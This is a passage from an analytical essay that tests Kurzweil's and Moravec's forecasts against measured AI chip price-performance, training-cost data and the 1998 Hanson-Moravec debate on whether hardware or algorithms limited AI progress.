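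Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research center, made a bolder forecast in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He divided the number of important technological developments each year by the world's population, found that the rate had peaked in 1873, and projected that by 2024 it would fall to the highest level reached in the Dark Ages. Kurzweil replied that the list of developments was arbitrary, according to the blog post *entering dark age of innovation nope* (2005). Huebner's second measure was US patents per head, which had peaked around 1915. By 1999 the rate had recovered to 75% of that peak, as Reason (2005) noted, and in the 2010s it passed the peak. Patent law has changed too much for this rise to prove that Americans became more inventive, but it means that one of Huebner's two measures no longer supports a decline.

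The latest dispute is about what AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a professional needs for them. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to these estimates and put its midpoint at June 6, 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so on this fit models would never handle tasks more than twice as long as they could then. The paper conceded that the data alone could not rule out continued exponential growth. According to Alexander, the next model released was already well above the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data up to May 2026. It found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier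 for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but it did not challenge the exponential growth.

### What could count against Kurzweil

A theory that says only that some new technology will eventually take over is almost impossible to disprove, because the successor may always be a few years away. Modis's forecasts are similarly hard to disprove, because he can say that a new S-curve has begun whenever a quantity passes its predicted ceiling. He did allow for a second wave of internet growth after a decade's lull.

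Kurzweil's published formula is easier to refute because it gives a figure for every year. One slow decade between two technologies would not refute it if the next decade made up the loss. But if the doubling time lengthened over twenty years or more, a period that included a complete change in how chips work, the formula would be wrong even if computing kept getting cheaper. The formula predicts that the doubling time would fall from 14 months in 2000 to 11 months by 2023, but his 2024 book puts the current figure at about 16 months. By his own numbers, computing has continued to improve exponentially, but the doubling time has stopped getting shorter.

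## Did computing get cheaper as fast as predicted

Kurzweil chose the machines in his price data himself, so an outside measurement is a better test. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing speed buyers of AI chips got per dollar in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

### What a dollar bought

The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI weighted them by spending, so a chip that sold in huge numbers counts for more than one that hardly anyone bought:

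performance per dollar = combined speed of all chips sold ÷ combined price of all chips sold

Prices are in constant late-2025 dollars. Speed is in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers rates the same as one that does 2×10^15 on 8-bit numbers, so a speedup gained only by using shorter numbers does not count as progress.

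A dollar bought 5.6×10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4×10^12 by the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters rises by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, still gives the same rate.

Performance per dollar improves mainly when a new generation of chips arrives. From 2023 to mid-2024 it grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most of the spending. A given chip hardly gets cheaper while it is on sale. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

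Three years of data, with one big change of hardware generation, is a short record. The increase from the first quarter to the last is about 2.5-fold, or 40% a year, somewhat below the fitted rate. But a longer comparison gives nearly the same doubling time. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, doubling every 21 months on average.

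### Earlier estimates

In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus found that computer performance had grown by about 55% a year since 1940, not far from the current rate for AI chips. He found only about a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War and a single sharp acceleration around the war, whereas Kurzweil drew a continuously steepening curve through much the same history.

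The pace quickened again for a while. According to AI Impacts (2017), computing power per dollar had grown tenfold every four years over the previous quarter century, doubling about every 14 months. Moravec and Kurzweil made their forecasts during this unusually fast period, and Kurzweil expected the pace to keep increasing.

The fall in computing prices slowed rather than accelerating. Katja Grace (2015) checked Moravec's graph partway through the period it covered. His trend implied a price of about $1 for a billion FLOP/s, and she estimated the real price at $3, which put computing less than two doublings behind his curve. Two years later, AI Impacts found that the price of 32-bit arithmetic on the cheapest graphics processors (GPUs) was falling only tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

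Later studies found faster progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covered 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. For the models AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.1 years, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) also found a doubling time of 2.1 years for AI chips. Both studies measured 32-bit arithmetic, even though AI developers were moving to 16-bit arithmetic and chip designers were adding special circuits for it.

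Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured 16-bit and 32-bit performance on Nvidia's data-center chips from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits. They did not adjust prices for inflation. Doing so would raise both rates slightly.

| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time |
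|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1940–2001 | 1.6 years |
| AI Impacts | Computers, 25 years to 2017 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit, to 2017 | 3 to 5 years |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 32-bit, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, 32-bit, 2010–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 32-bit, 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 2.0 years |
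| Epoch AI | AI chips sold 2023–2025, bit-operations | 1.7 years |
| Kurzweil | His formula's value for 2023 | 0.9 years |

None of the measurements made since 2001 comes near Kurzweil's doubling time of 0.9 years. The closest published figure is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which would mean doubling every 1.1 years. But it describes speed and leaves out price, and the usual version compares older chips working on 16-bit numbers with newer ones working on 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Designers can't keep shortening the numbers for long, since 4 bits can be halved only twice.

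### The $1,000 test

Moravec and Kurzweil both named a speed that $1,000 would buy. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on the average AI chip bought

1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar × $1,000 ÷ 8 bits = 1.75×10^14 eight-bit operations per second.

This is more than Moravec's 10^14. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show that this threshold was passed at the start of 2025, before his deadline of 2030.

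It is also nearly 60 times less than the 10^16 that Kurzweil expected in 2023. At 49% a year, $1,000 would buy that much around 2036, thirteen years late. The confidence interval gives a range from late 2033 to early 2039. His earlier figure of 2×10^16 would take until about 2037.

These results depend on how one counts an operation and whose price one uses. The table shows what happens when each choice changes separately.

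| What $1,000 buys at the end of 2025 | Operations per second | Times short of 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, 8-bit, peak speed | 1.75×10^14 | 57 |
| The same, 16-bit | 8.8×10^13 | 114 |
| The same, 4-bit | 3.5×10^14 | 29 |
| 8-bit, at 20% to 70% of peak speed | 3.5×10^13 to 1.2×10^14 | 82 to 286 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit, at what Google pays | 4.5×10^14 | 22 |
| Average AI chip, 8-bit, with $1,000 in the money of 2000 | 3.3×10^14 | 30 |

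Moravec's figure lies in the middle of this range, so his forecast can look good or bad depending on which plausible measure is used. Kurzweil's figure lies far outside the range, and is off by a factor of about twelve even when using Google's cost and year-2000 dollars.

### How the choices matter

Epoch AI found that the matrix circuits on AI chips are on average 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, as the ordinary circuits are with 32-bit numbers. These gains account for about half of the improvement in chip performance since the matrix circuits were introduced.

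Neither forecaster said how many bits a brain's "calculation" has, but eight is a reasonable choice. Both men were estimating the speed needed to run a mind, and a trained network usually tolerates shorter numbers than a network in training. Eight bits is also fair to Kurzweil, who expected neural-network calculations to be much cheaper than ordinary ones. Sixteen bits would match how developers mostly trained their models in 2025. Epoch AI projected in *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) that 8-bit training would become standard only around 2028 if it spread as fast as earlier formats did, and 4-bit training was still unstable.

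Converting bit-operations into 8-bit operations assumes that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed. It usually does, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The GB300 uses the same processor, and Epoch AI's 200-fold comparison with the P100 suggests that Epoch rated the GB300 at 4 bits. If so, the average for 8-bit arithmetic is nearer 1.5×10^14, which is still above Moravec's threshold.

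Peak speed is a more serious problem for Moravec's forecast. Manufacturers calculate it as if every circuit were always busy, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated that AI training uses between 20% and 70% of peak speed. Moravec's 100 million MIPS counted instructions that a program actually carries out, so the lower row in the table is arguably the right one for his forecast. At the end of 2025, the average AI chip fell short of his figure if it ran below 57% of its peak.

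Prices also include the seller's profit. Nvidia has high margins and receives most of the money that companies spend on AI chips. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, so Epoch AI used what they pay their manufacturing partners as the price. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much speed per dollar as the average chip, though an outside customer could not have bought it at that price. Trade rules also affect speed per dollar. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to satisfy US limits on exports to China, and it gave buyers about a third of the H100's speed per dollar.

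Two other adjustments work in opposite directions. Epoch AI's prices cover the chip and its board, but both forecasters meant a whole computer, which would do somewhat worse on the test. Adjusting for inflation would help Kurzweil's forecast, because his curve is in constant dollars. US consumer prices rose by almost 90% between 2000 and 2025, so $1,000 when he published the curve is worth nearly $1,900 now.

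### Gaming cards and missing memory

Moravec wrote about home computers, and home buyers get better value than data centers do. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card released in 2018 at prices from about $1,000, has a peak speed of 1.1×10^14 operations per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. By that measure, Moravec's machine arrived more than ten years before his deadline. But in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the same card reaches only 1.3×10^13. AMD's RX 7600, a $270 card from 2023, provides about 8×10^13 32-bit operations per second per $1,000, which is still slightly too slow. His hardware date could therefore be 2018, 2025 or a year or two from now, all of which fit "before 2030".

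At the usual ratio of one megabyte of memory per MIPS, Moravec's machine would also need 100 million megabytes. Moravec thought customers kept computers near this ratio by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory. He wrote that machines with too little memory for their speed seem fast but can run only small programs.

AI chips no longer follow Moravec's ratio of memory to speed. The B300 performs about 4.5×10^15 eight-bit operations per second but has only 270 gigabytes of fast memory, roughly 1/17,000 of what his rule requires. Holding 100 million megabytes would take about 370 of these chips. Ordinary computer memory is much cheaper than the kind attached to AI chips, but that quantity would still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

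Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory per dollar on Nvidia's data-center chips grew by only 9% a year, doubling every eight years, and that memory bandwidth grew by 8% a year. The cost of operations fell much faster than the cost of supplying them with data, which is one reason chips rarely reach their peak speeds.

How much this counts against Moravec depends on whether he was right to assume one byte per synapse. The largest openly published language models have a trillion or so parameters, about a hundredth of the number of synapses he assumed. If that is enough for a humanlike mind, he greatly overestimated the memory needed. But $1,000 would not buy enough fast memory for those models either. Home computers have more or less reached the speed he predicted, but they do not meet his full specification.

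### Testing the accelerating curve

Kurzweil's defenders answer that an estimate covering only ten or twenty years captures one technology as its S-curve flattens and misses the longer trend. A 2023 attempt to refit his curve made this argument. It found a doubling time that was 0.93 years in 2023 and shortening every year, and projected that computing would become about a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with only about ten times under an ordinary exponential.

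That forecast is specific enough to test against the three years of data that followed. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 is 2.75 years. With a constant doubling time of 0.93 years, performance per dollar would have grown by

2^(2.75 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 7.8 times,

and a shortening doubling time would give more. Kurzweil's own formula gives 8.4 times. The measured gain was about 2.5 times. Even at 66% a year, the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval, it would have been only four times.

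Even during the Blackwell spurt, performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year, which is slightly slower than the refitted curve requires on average. Another spurt may be on the way, but computing would have to sustain the curve's average rate just to stop falling further behind. For computing to become a thousand times cheaper by mid-2030, performance per dollar would have to double about every six months from the end of 2025.

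The high prices of the AI boom are a better explanation for the shortfall, but they seem to account for only a small part of it. Buyers were competing for scarce chips, and manufacturing costs may have fallen faster than prices did. Even counted at cost, though, Google's chips are only a few times better value than the average, while Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 would buy 10^17 operations per second by the end of 2025, more than 500 times the measured figure. The formula predicted that computing would reach the late-2025 measured level in 2017, so computing was about eight and a half years behind the forecast by then, up from about seven years in early 2023.

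The boom also tests Kurzweil's model, in which rising spending on computing shortens the doubling time. Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about sixteenfold, from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. AI chips are only part of the world's spending on computing, and new designs take years, so some of the benefit may come later. So far, though, this increase in demand has not made computing cheaper any faster than between 1940 and 2001.

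Kurzweil's curve still seemed to fit in 2023 because his chart has to cover about twenty powers of ten to show the whole period since 1900, so even a hundredfold miss takes up only a tenth of its height. The refit's newest point, the RX 7600 at 8×10^13 operations per second per $1,000, looked close enough to the line, although Kurzweil's formula gives more than 10^16 for that year. A chart on that scale can show that computing has become enormously cheaper, but not whether the doubling time is one year or two.

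### Why Moravec's date did better

Moravec's price trend has held up, unlike Kurzweil's. The computing speed that $1,000 buys rose from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 1.75×10^14 eight-bit operations per second at the end of 2025. That is a little over 27 doublings, or one about every 16 months, while Moravec's published date required one every 18 months. Very fast growth in the 1990s made up for slower growth since. This comparison treats an 8-bit operation as equal to one of his instructions, but the 32-bit speed of the RX 7600 gives almost the same pace up to 2023.

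The larger reason for his success is his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. The table shows when $1,000 buys the computing power each man attributed to the brain, under three price trends. For Kurzweil, it uses his 2005 estimate.

| Price trend | Brain of 10^14 (Moravec) | Brain of 10^16 (Kurzweil) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months from 1990 | End of 2029 | About 2040 |
| Kurzweil's formula | 2016 | End of 2022 |
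| AI chips as measured, 8-bit | Early 2025 | About 2036 |

If Kurzweil had used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, he would have predicted that matching hardware would arrive in 2016, about nine years too early for the average AI chip. His lower estimate in 2024 lets him say that the hardware has arrived, but computing still got cheaper more slowly than he predicted. If Moravec had used Kurzweil's earlier, higher estimate, he would have predicted about 2040, which on present trends would be a few years too late.

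At the measured rate, a hundredfold difference in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the arrival of the $1,000 machine by eleven to twelve years, so whether the machine already exists depends on which estimate is right. We cannot tell from chip prices which one is. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations per second, Moravec's date will also prove about six years too early.

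## How much of the growth came from spending

The growth in computing power per $1,000 explains only part of the growth in training compute, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were trained on hardware that cost far more than $1,000. The rest depends on how much companies were willing to spend on a single training run.

### The break around 2010

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 landmark machine-learning systems, the oldest from 1952. Compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before the deep-learning era and every 4 to 9 months since it began. The data show no sudden jump, and the rates are almost the same whether the era is dated from 2010 or 2012.

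Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months by the central estimate, close to the rate at which computers were getting cheaper. Nordhaus's figure of 55% a year means that the computing a dollar could buy doubled every 19 months. So for almost sixty years, developers seem to have used more computing mainly because the same money bought more of it. The evidence is thin, since only 19 systems cover the whole period. Early researchers could also get more computing by letting their machines run longer, because the smallest system needed only about 30,000 operations, which a 1-MIPS computer could do in a few hundredths of a second. Still, a forecaster who plotted training compute in 1998 would have seen no sign that increased spending would soon matter.

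DeepMind built the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues found that AlphaGo and other large corporate projects used 10 to 100 times as much computing as ordinary systems of the same years, and they attributed the gap to bigger training budgets.

In a 2024 update with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI found that training compute for models among the ten largest at release grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. One possible reason is that early deep-learning experiments used little of the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly on small clusters, but beyond about 10^22 operations they needed large dedicated ones. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the slowdown partly depends on which models one counts.

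Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), or doubled every 5.2 months.

### Dividing up the growth

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the number of operations that each dollar buys. Growth rates therefore multiply too. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which leaves

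5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43

for cheaper computing. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms:

spending's share = log 3.5 ÷ log 5 ≈ 78%.

Training compute doubles about 2.3 times a year. Higher spending accounts for 1.8 of those doublings, and cheaper computing accounts for the other 0.5.

The leftover factor of 1.43 is close to the factor of 1.49 by which AI chips' performance per dollar improved each year from 2023 to 2025. The two need not match exactly, because a training run also requires servers, networking and electricity, and developers may learn to use more of the chips' capacity. Epoch AI found that the fraction of peak speed developers achieved rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, though only 22 models had usable figures.

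The 78% is approximate because companies rarely publish their costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) provide the best check in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They calculated costs from the hardware each developer used and found that, for 41 of the largest models since 2016, the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Google trained some of these models on its own chips, whose prices the researchers had to estimate. Without those models, the rate rises to 3.0-fold a year.

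Epoch AI also lists costs of $2 million for GPT-3, $40 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, all in 2023 dollars. Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations to train, the most of any model on the list.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in cost | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language models, current rates | 5 times a year | 3.5 times a year | 78% |
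| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68-fold | 20-fold | 71% |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 1,600-fold | 250-fold | 75% |
| Largest models of any kind | 4.2 times a year | 2.4 times a year | 61% |
| The same, with costs for Google's chips left out | 4.2 times a year | 3.0 times a year | 77% |

The last two rows are rougher than the others because they combine compute growth since 2018 with cost growth since 2016. Comparing two models can also give very misleading results. In the same list, GPT-3 cost 500 times as much as GPT-2 but used about 160 times as much computing, which would put spending's share of the growth above 100%.

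An older estimate gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that costs rose by about 0.5 powers of ten a year between 2009 and 2022, while compute rose by 0.7, so spending supplied roughly 70% of the growth. This is weaker evidence because the paper's main method calculated each cost by dividing the model's compute by a general trend in chip prices, which guaranteed a steady gap between cost growth and compute growth.

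Spending therefore probably accounted for 60% to 80% of the growth. Even the lowest estimate in the table is more than half.

### Where longer training runs fit

The training time of leading language models has also grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This can't be counted as a third source of growth, alongside spending and better chips, because 3.5 × 1.4 × 1.49 is about 7.3, well above the actual rate of 5.

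The mistake is to count the longer runs twice. Cottier and colleagues calculate the hardware cost of a run roughly as

cost = value of one chip × chip-hours used × fraction of its value a chip loses per hour,

where chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run. Chips lose value because better ones keep coming out, so a year after its release a chip is worth about 72% of its original price. A company that keeps the same cluster running for twice as long uses twice the chip-hours and pays twice as much. The 1.4 is therefore already inside the 3.5. Taking it out leaves 2.5, the yearly growth in the value of the hardware that works on one model at the same time:

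5 ≈ 2.5 (bigger clusters) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.43 (cheaper computing).

On a logarithmic scale that is 57%, 21% and 22%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated directly that the purchase price of the hardware used for each model rose 2.5-fold a year. The agreement is partly luck, since their data start in 2016 and their figures for costs and training times imply a rate of 2.0-fold a year.

Longer training runs usually count as extra spending for AI companies now, because their clusters would seldom otherwise stand idle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry cannot buy enough computing to meet demand, so using chips to train one model for another month keeps them from other work. Even if longer runs are treated as free, bigger clusters alone account for more than half of the growth.

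Epoch AI instead divides the growth since 2018 into physical factors. The number of chips rose 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. The gain in chip speed reflects both hardware progress and higher spending per chip, since faster chips usually cost more. The growth in the number of chips therefore understates the growth in spending on hardware.

### The same models on a constant budget

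GPT-4 took 68 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If OpenAI had never spent more on a run than it spent on GPT-3, only cheaper computing could have closed that gap:

log 68 ÷ log 1.43 ≈ 12 years.

If spending had stayed at GPT-3's level, a training run the size of GPT-4's would have come in early 2032. It actually came by March 2023, less than three years after GPT-3. Using the measured gain in chip performance per dollar, a factor of 1.49 a year, the date would be about the start of 2031, and using an older Epoch AI estimate of 1.35, it would be 2034. A run the size of Grok 4's would have come about 21 years after GPT-3 instead of five.

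These dates are for training runs of a given size, and better algorithms would have brought some of the same abilities sooner. But the dates may be too early, because the calculation assumes chips would have improved as fast as they did. Without the AI boom, Nvidia would have had less reason to redesign its processors for neural networks.

The constant budget in this example, $2 million, is also far above what Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind. AlexNet fits their picture best. Krizhevsky used two gaming graphics cards that sold for about $500 each, so the deep-learning boom began on a $1,000 machine, not counting the rest of the computer. But the field could not have gone much further on that budget. Even at the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of the average AI chip, running at full 16-bit speed, would have needed about 110 years to train GPT-3.

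### Hanson's question

Moravec had not always assumed a $1,000 budget. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* assumed a $1 million machine. But by 1998 he expected that nobody would let a machine worth tens of millions of dollars be "wasted" on things people can do.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any researcher had. If it depended on the typical one, the field could speed up by buying supercomputers for a few researchers and firing everyone else, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

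Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would multiply their computing power by 100, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still be worthwhile by Moravec's own logic, because even after such a cut each of those laboratories would have ten times as much computing power as before.

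Moravec also had practical reasons to doubt that money could buy useful speed. During a 1992 sabbatical at the computer maker Thinking Machines, he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a machine with 4,096 small processors. Because the processors exchanged data slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, about twice the speed of his desktop workstation. Big parallel machines became a good buy for AI only later, when researchers had programs that suited them, such as neural networks.

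A few days later he turned his intuition into a small model. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and human-level AI needs 100 million. Computing power rises in proportion to the money spent on it, and its price halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, the field spends $200 million a year, and its workstations are fast enough in year 20. Firing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the others moves the date to year 19. Keeping one in eight, each with eight times the original computing power, moves it to year 17. With only ten researchers, each using a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14.

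He did not believe in the last scenario because he thought many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets," so ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. Hanson replied that the model still lacked what economists call a production function, a rule for how many successful trials a given number of researchers will produce with given machines. Without one, nobody could say how to divide the money between researchers and machines. If adding researchers never became less useful, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

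Another commenter, David Villa, argued that $20 million was a reasonable price for proving that human-level AI was possible, and that a little more might buy something smarter than people. Moravec thought the real cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that almost nobody saw enough promise in AI to pay it. Since computing power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with money, he preferred to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash project that might save a few years.

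### Moravec's model with a billion-dollar machine

The hardware part of his model fits into one formula. If M is the yearly cost of each machine and T is the time in which the price of computing halves,

year = T × log2($100 billion ÷ M).

At M = $100 billion, the machine is fast enough from the start. The table extends Moravec's four scenarios to larger budgets and adds a column for the slower pace at which AI chips have recently improved. Like his figures, it rounds fractions of a year up.

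| Yearly cost of each machine | Ready in year, if prices halve every year | Ready in year, if prices halve every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (1,000 researchers) | 20 | 34 |
| $200,000 (500 researchers) | 19 | 33 |
| $800,000 (125 researchers) | 17 | 29 |
| $10 million (10 researchers) | 14 | 23 |
| $1 billion | 7 | 12 |
| $10 billion | 4 | 6 |

Moving from a workstation to a billion-dollar machine saves 13 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec assumed, and 22 years at the slower pace of 49% a year. His case for patience depended on the annual doubling, which leaves a crash program little to offer. At 49%, a company that can triple its budget gains much more by spending than by waiting a year. Moravec was right that a single purchase buys only a proportional increase in computing, but budgets can also grow exponentially, and since 2020 they have grown faster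 than chips have improved.

A billion dollars a year is five times the whole field's spending in his model, so cutting salaries could not have paid for it. The companies that eventually bought such machines also kept their researchers. In four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs and computing hardware for 47% to 64%. This is close to the even split in Moravec's first scenario. The total budget, which Hanson had treated as fixed, grew.

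The model predicts only when the hardware will be ready, and in hindsight his worry about lottery tickets seems reasonable. In 2004 Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had spent about $6 million linking 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran more than 10^13 operations per second. Ten such machines would have matched his estimate for the brain, at a cost of about $60 million. Nobody built such a system for AI, and nobody in 2004 knew how to program one to think like a person.

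Once companies started to pay, they went far past Moravec's threshold. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million in value it lost during the training run. If training took about three months, as outside estimates suggest, the machine averaged more than 2×10^18 operations per second, over 20,000 times what Moravec thought a brain needed. In his model, spending more lets one machine match one brain sooner, but the model leaves out training, which is what OpenAI needed the money for.

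### Whether cheap computing brought the money

Defenders of the 1990s method can reply that the spending was a result of falling prices. Kurzweil made a similar argument in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), where he described a feedback loop in which a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective. Axios calls the present boom a "classic Jevons Paradox", after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, as computing gets cheaper, people find so many more uses for it that total spending rises. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, though some of that goes to leases and power contracts for later years rather than chips.

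Computing had to become much cheaper before models like GPT-4 could be trained. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost about $20 million each, so buying enough of them to train GPT-3 within a year would have cost about $65 billion. Buying enough for GPT-4 would have cost over $4 trillion, almost half of US economic output in 1998. Nobody could plausibly have spent that much on AI, so the split of 78% to 22% describes the 2020s and not the whole period since Moravec wrote.

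Falling prices do not explain why spending took off when it did, though. Before 2010, computing became about 35% cheaper each year, and the amount used in leading systems grew by roughly 50% a year, so developers' spending stayed about level. In the 2020s, computing has become about 30% cheaper each year, but the amount used has grown fivefold each year. Something other than price must have changed, and the obvious candidate is that deep learning gave developers a reason to expect better results from larger training runs.

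Defenders of the forecasts could still argue that cheap hardware was an indirect cause of the spending. Krizhevsky could try his idea because two gaming cards had become powerful enough. His success persuaded companies to invest, and their products then brought in more money. Moravec expected something similar. He told Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, and he told Villa that commercial robots could attract investment "dwarfing any government program". The $700 billion is roughly twice what the whole Apollo program cost in today's money. Moravec was wrong about the product, since chatbots attracted the money before household robots did, but he saw that commercial demand could bring in money that governments would not provide.

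This preserves the link between cheaper computing and AI, but it doesn't support a date based on the computing power of a $1,000 machine. As a rough extrapolation from the recent rate of price decline, a training run that cost $2 million in 2020 would have cost about $70 million in 2010. Google took in $29 billion that year and could have paid several times as much, but it had no transformer, much less data suitable for training, and no evidence that the result would be worth having. A run of that size was therefore affordable at least ten years before GPT-3, and its timing depended on when someone learned enough to consider it worthwhile.

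## Did computing power or better algorithms set the pace

If Google could have paid in 2010 for a training run the size of GPT-3's but had no idea what to do with one, then hardware was not the only thing holding AI back. Hanson raised this possibility in 1998. Moravec's evidence came largely from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, where programs had improved as computers got faster. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought progress there was limited by computing power. They preferred problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge people had to encode. If they were right, faster computers would improve chess programs but do little to give programs common sense.

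Moravec replied that pioneers such as Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly. He maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of 1998, though he granted that if a few researchers received 100 teraops overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second, his own figure for the brain, so he did not think brain-equivalent compute would be enough by itself.

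Each man in the 1998 argument was partly right about language. GPT-3 learned a great deal of common sense from roughly a terabyte of text, which no processor could have supplied. But nobody had to encode that knowledge by hand, because a large enough computer could extract it from the text. Neither side had quite allowed for computing power becoming a way to acquire knowledge.

In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg asked Moravec, "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec did not answer the question, but he said he considered neural networks much inferior to more specialized designs for controlling robots. He reasoned that brains have to use masses of slow components and robots do not. He was thus counting on computing power but expected a different kind of program to use it.

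### Measuring a better algorithm

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the path from money to ability into two conversions:

performance = f_a(f_h(dollars)).

The function f_h, price-performance, turns dollars into operations. The function f_a, algorithmic efficiency, turns operations into performance. The 1990s price curves describe only f_h.

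Researchers measure algorithmic progress, f_a, by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one's performance. If the old method reaches some error rate after C operations and the new one reaches it after C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. With a gain of 10, the new method needs 10^20 operations to reach an error rate that took the old one 10^21. Multiplying a training run's physical compute by this gain gives its effective compute.

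In the best-known early measurement, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. The price-performance of chips improved roughly 7- to 10-fold in those years, so better algorithms did more than cheaper chips to lower the cost of matching AlexNet. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 100,000-fold. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the price-performance of chips doubled every two years, cheaper chips account for a factor of 4 in that 200-fold drop.

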